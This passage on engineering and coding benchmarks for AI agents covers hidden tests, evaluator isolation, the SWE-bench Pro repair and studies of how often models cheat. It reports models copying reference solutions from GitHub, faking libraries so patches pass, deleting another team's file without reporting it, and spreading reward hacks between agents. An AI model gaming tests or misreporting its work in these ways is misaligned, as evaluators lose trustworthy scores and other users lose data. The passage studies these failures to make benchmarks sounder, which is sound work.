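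A testbench usually checks only a sample of what the design must do. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible input pairs. If the testbench tries 100 of them and reports the expected outputs, a circuit that stores those 100 answers will pass but be wrong for nearly all other inputs. AutoChip likewise used one testbench both to return the expected outputs and to decide the score.

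Hidden tests can expose such a circuit. If a circuit fails on a share q of all inputs, m randomly chosen hidden tests will catch it with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m

For the circuit with stored answers, q is above 0.99, so a single hidden test nearly always exposes it. A circuit that fails on 1% of inputs passes all 100 hidden tests 37% of the time and all 300 tests 5% of the time. Hidden tests are therefore much better at exposing memorised answers than rare faults.

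Hidden checks also have to be fair, so *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) requires each one to match a requirement that the system can read. The evaluation's designers first write a plan with the intended behaviour, safety limits and abnormal conditions, then derive both the public brief and the hidden tests from it. A failed test should then indicate a fault in the controller rather than a rule the system was never given.

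### Hidden operating conditions

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures how well engineering results carry over to conditions the system hasn't seen. On 21 of its 26 tasks, the same scoring rule applies to the cases provided and to a hidden set. On average, models scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases and overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points when asked to predict them.

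One task is to improve a procedure for sizing concrete buildings. The grader applies the procedure to ten unseen buildings with different heights, materials and exposure to wind. Another task is to design an electric aircraft. The system can measure parts with simulated bench tools, write its own model of the physics and make a few practice flights, but it can't run the grading simulator, which flies the design in 34 hidden conditions. Only one of 112 attempts reached the estimated achievable limit.

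The hidden cases may be harder than the provided ones, so the 18-point gap doesn't prove that the systems fitted the provided cases. Scoring the starting design on both sets would help separate the two explanations. Suppose the starting design scores 40 on the provided cases and 30 on the hidden ones, and the finished design scores 80 and 60. The final gap is 20 points, but 10 of them were there at the start. The system gained 40 points on the provided cases and 30 on the hidden ones, so three quarters of the improvement carried over.

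The provided cases were still useful for choosing between designs. For the seven strongest models, choosing the attempt with the highest final grade out of eight raised the average score by 14 to 18 points. Choosing the attempt that did best on the provided cases gave about half of that gain.

### When the simulator is at fault

Hidden cases don't help if they all run in the same faulty simulator. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search for better solar panel shapes. The first runs produced extremely high-scoring designs that violated the laws of physics. Some had floating tiers, and others exploited the way the optics simulator divides a continuous problem into discrete steps. The researchers inspected the winning designs with the help of a coding system, changed the scoring function or the simulator to rule out the fault,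 and searched again.

A second solver with a different discretisation would probably have exposed the discretisation fault, because an advantage that depends on one set of steps should disappear with another. But it would have missed the floating tiers unless it also checked how the structure was supported. A second solver is therefore useful only if it differs from the first in whatever is in doubt. The more detailed stent model was a good choice by this standard, because it added crimping and material damage.

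*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) lets systems submit optical and electronic designs to the evaluator a limited number of times while they work. The evaluator runs in a separate container, which receives only the final design, rebuilds it and recalculates its performance. This stops a system from altering the evaluator or reporting false results, but not from exploiting a weakness in the simulation. The tasks remained difficult even with access to the evaluator. GPT-6 Astra used it about 25 times per task and produced valid designs for all 16 open-ended problems, but only two met their performance targets.

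### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues published an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, so 480 (66%) were faulty or needed a task-specific change. The table groups these 480 by main problem and gives each problem's usual effect on scores.

| Problem | Tasks | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or container decides the result regardless of the solution | 247 | Lowers |
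| Tests require something that the instructions don't mention | 141 | Lowers |
| Tests are insufficient | 34 | Raises |
| Instructions reveal part of the solution or tests | 22 | Raises |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

In one task, the program had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app". None of the systems tested on the original version solved it. After engineers added the missing rule, all five systems tested solved it. In other tasks, the grader couldn't install its tests when a correct patch had changed one of the same files, and Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs as a result.

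Weak tests could inflate the result. In one caching task, the tests covered only the error cases, so a patch could pass even if its functions for reading and writing the cache did nothing useful.

Problems that usually lower scores affected 403 tasks, and problems that raise them affected 56. These counts can't be converted into percentage points, because a faulty test doesn't necessarily change the result of a given run. They do show that a benchmark can reject a lot of correct work while also crediting copied solutions. The two errors don't cancel out, because they affect different systems by different amounts.

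Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the suspected faults. When one of them revised an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution tried to solve the task from the new text alone. The team kept the revision only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. They discarded tasks with wrong tests instead of rewriting the instructions to match them.

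### Restricting the network and grading again

During an earlier round of repairs, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, a public code-hosting site, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of these tasks again. The other 114, or 16% of the benchmark, are only a rough measure of the inflation, because the model might have failed some of them by chance and may have remembered some of the 237 solutions from training.

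They also cite *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark. With leaked solutions blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so it can't explain most of the drop.

The revised protocol lets the container connect only to the model provider while the system works. It also disables web tools that run outside the container and removes the fix from the project's stored history. Afterwards, the scaffold saves the system's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. Changes to programs and libraries outside the patch don't carry over.

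Both measures made a difference. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. With it closed, some models that couldn't download a library made a fake one. Their solutions passed in the original container and failed in the clean one. A fake library inside the patch itself would carry over, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches. (Their scaffold comparison graded each run in the container that the system had used, so it lacked the protection of a clean container.)

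A complete ban on the web makes a test less realistic, because engineers look things up. Cole and colleagues instead let systems read a snapshot of the web from 1 October 2026, but did not let them download software, data or models. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a set of 47 engineering problems, makes the evaluator's files read-only and takes the score from the evaluator's output, never from a file that the system wrote. Thaman (2026), in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that simple precautions of this kind reduced cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% of runs without lowering the success rate.

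### How often models cheat

In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

Faisal counted tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the system should respect. In one scenario, a system that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Such behaviour is a good reason to supervise a system, but it wouldn't raise the score of a bracket or a circuit. Because the rates include such behaviour, they can't be used to adjust engineering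 benchmark scores downward.

The small differences between models are also uncertain. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so a single cheating run in one scenario could produce an average of 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models.

A few words in the instructions can change whether using a tool counts as cheating. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability", and the model used a chess program in all 20 games. When the instructions defined ability as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. An engineering benchmark should therefore state which files, programs and websites the system may use.

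Detection is imperfect too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for rule-breaking in recorded runs, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. All five models in that test cheated at least once (The Next Web, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, July 2026). *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language-model judge worked well in clear cases and that hidden tests added little to it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by placing known loopholes in the tasks, so that software can detect when a system uses one.

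Scaffolds that run several models in parallel can also spread cheating between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, told models that any work that passed the visible tests would count, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still did. A scaffold that shares attempts between models should therefore probably remove rejected cheats from the shared record, not just label them.

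In a well-isolated benchmark, deliberate cheating may matter much less than poor transfer to new conditions. Cole and colleagues gave zero to every attempt in which a cheat reached the graded files. This changed eight of 2,912 scores and none of the rankings, whereas scores on the provided and hidden cases differed by 18 points on average.

### What to check in an engineering benchmark

A reader should first check whether the system could open the testbench, the solver's input files or a reference model, and then whether the feedback and the score come from the same evaluator. The benchmarks discussed so far differ a lot on both points.

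| Benchmark | What the system learns while working | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoChip | Failed tests, with expected outputs | The same testbench |
| CAD with finite-element feedback | Failed requirements and margins | The same CalculiX checks |
| PhysDesignBench | Results from a limited number of evaluator runs | A new evaluation of the rebuilt design |
| SimuVerity | Results of its own simulations | Test scenarios that it can't see |
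| OWE-Bench, aircraft task | Part measurements and practice flights | A private simulator with 34 hidden conditions |

A high score in the first row shows that a circuit passes a particular testbench. A high score on the CAD briefs shows that a design meets the listed requirements in one solver, which may be exactly what a customer asked for. Only the evaluations in the last two rows directly test designs under operating conditions that the system couldn't tune them to.

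A company can apply the same precautions to its own trials. It can withhold some load cases that follow from the specification, keep reference files out of the container, and rebuild the final design from the submitted files before testing it. It can also run a second solver on the finished design, even if that solver is too slow to use in the loop.

Hidden cases also become less useful as a team reuses them. If a team tests 20 scaffold versions on the same hidden load cases and picks the best, it has tuned the scaffold to those cases. To find out how good the chosen version is, the team needs to test it on new cases, not just run it again on the old ones.
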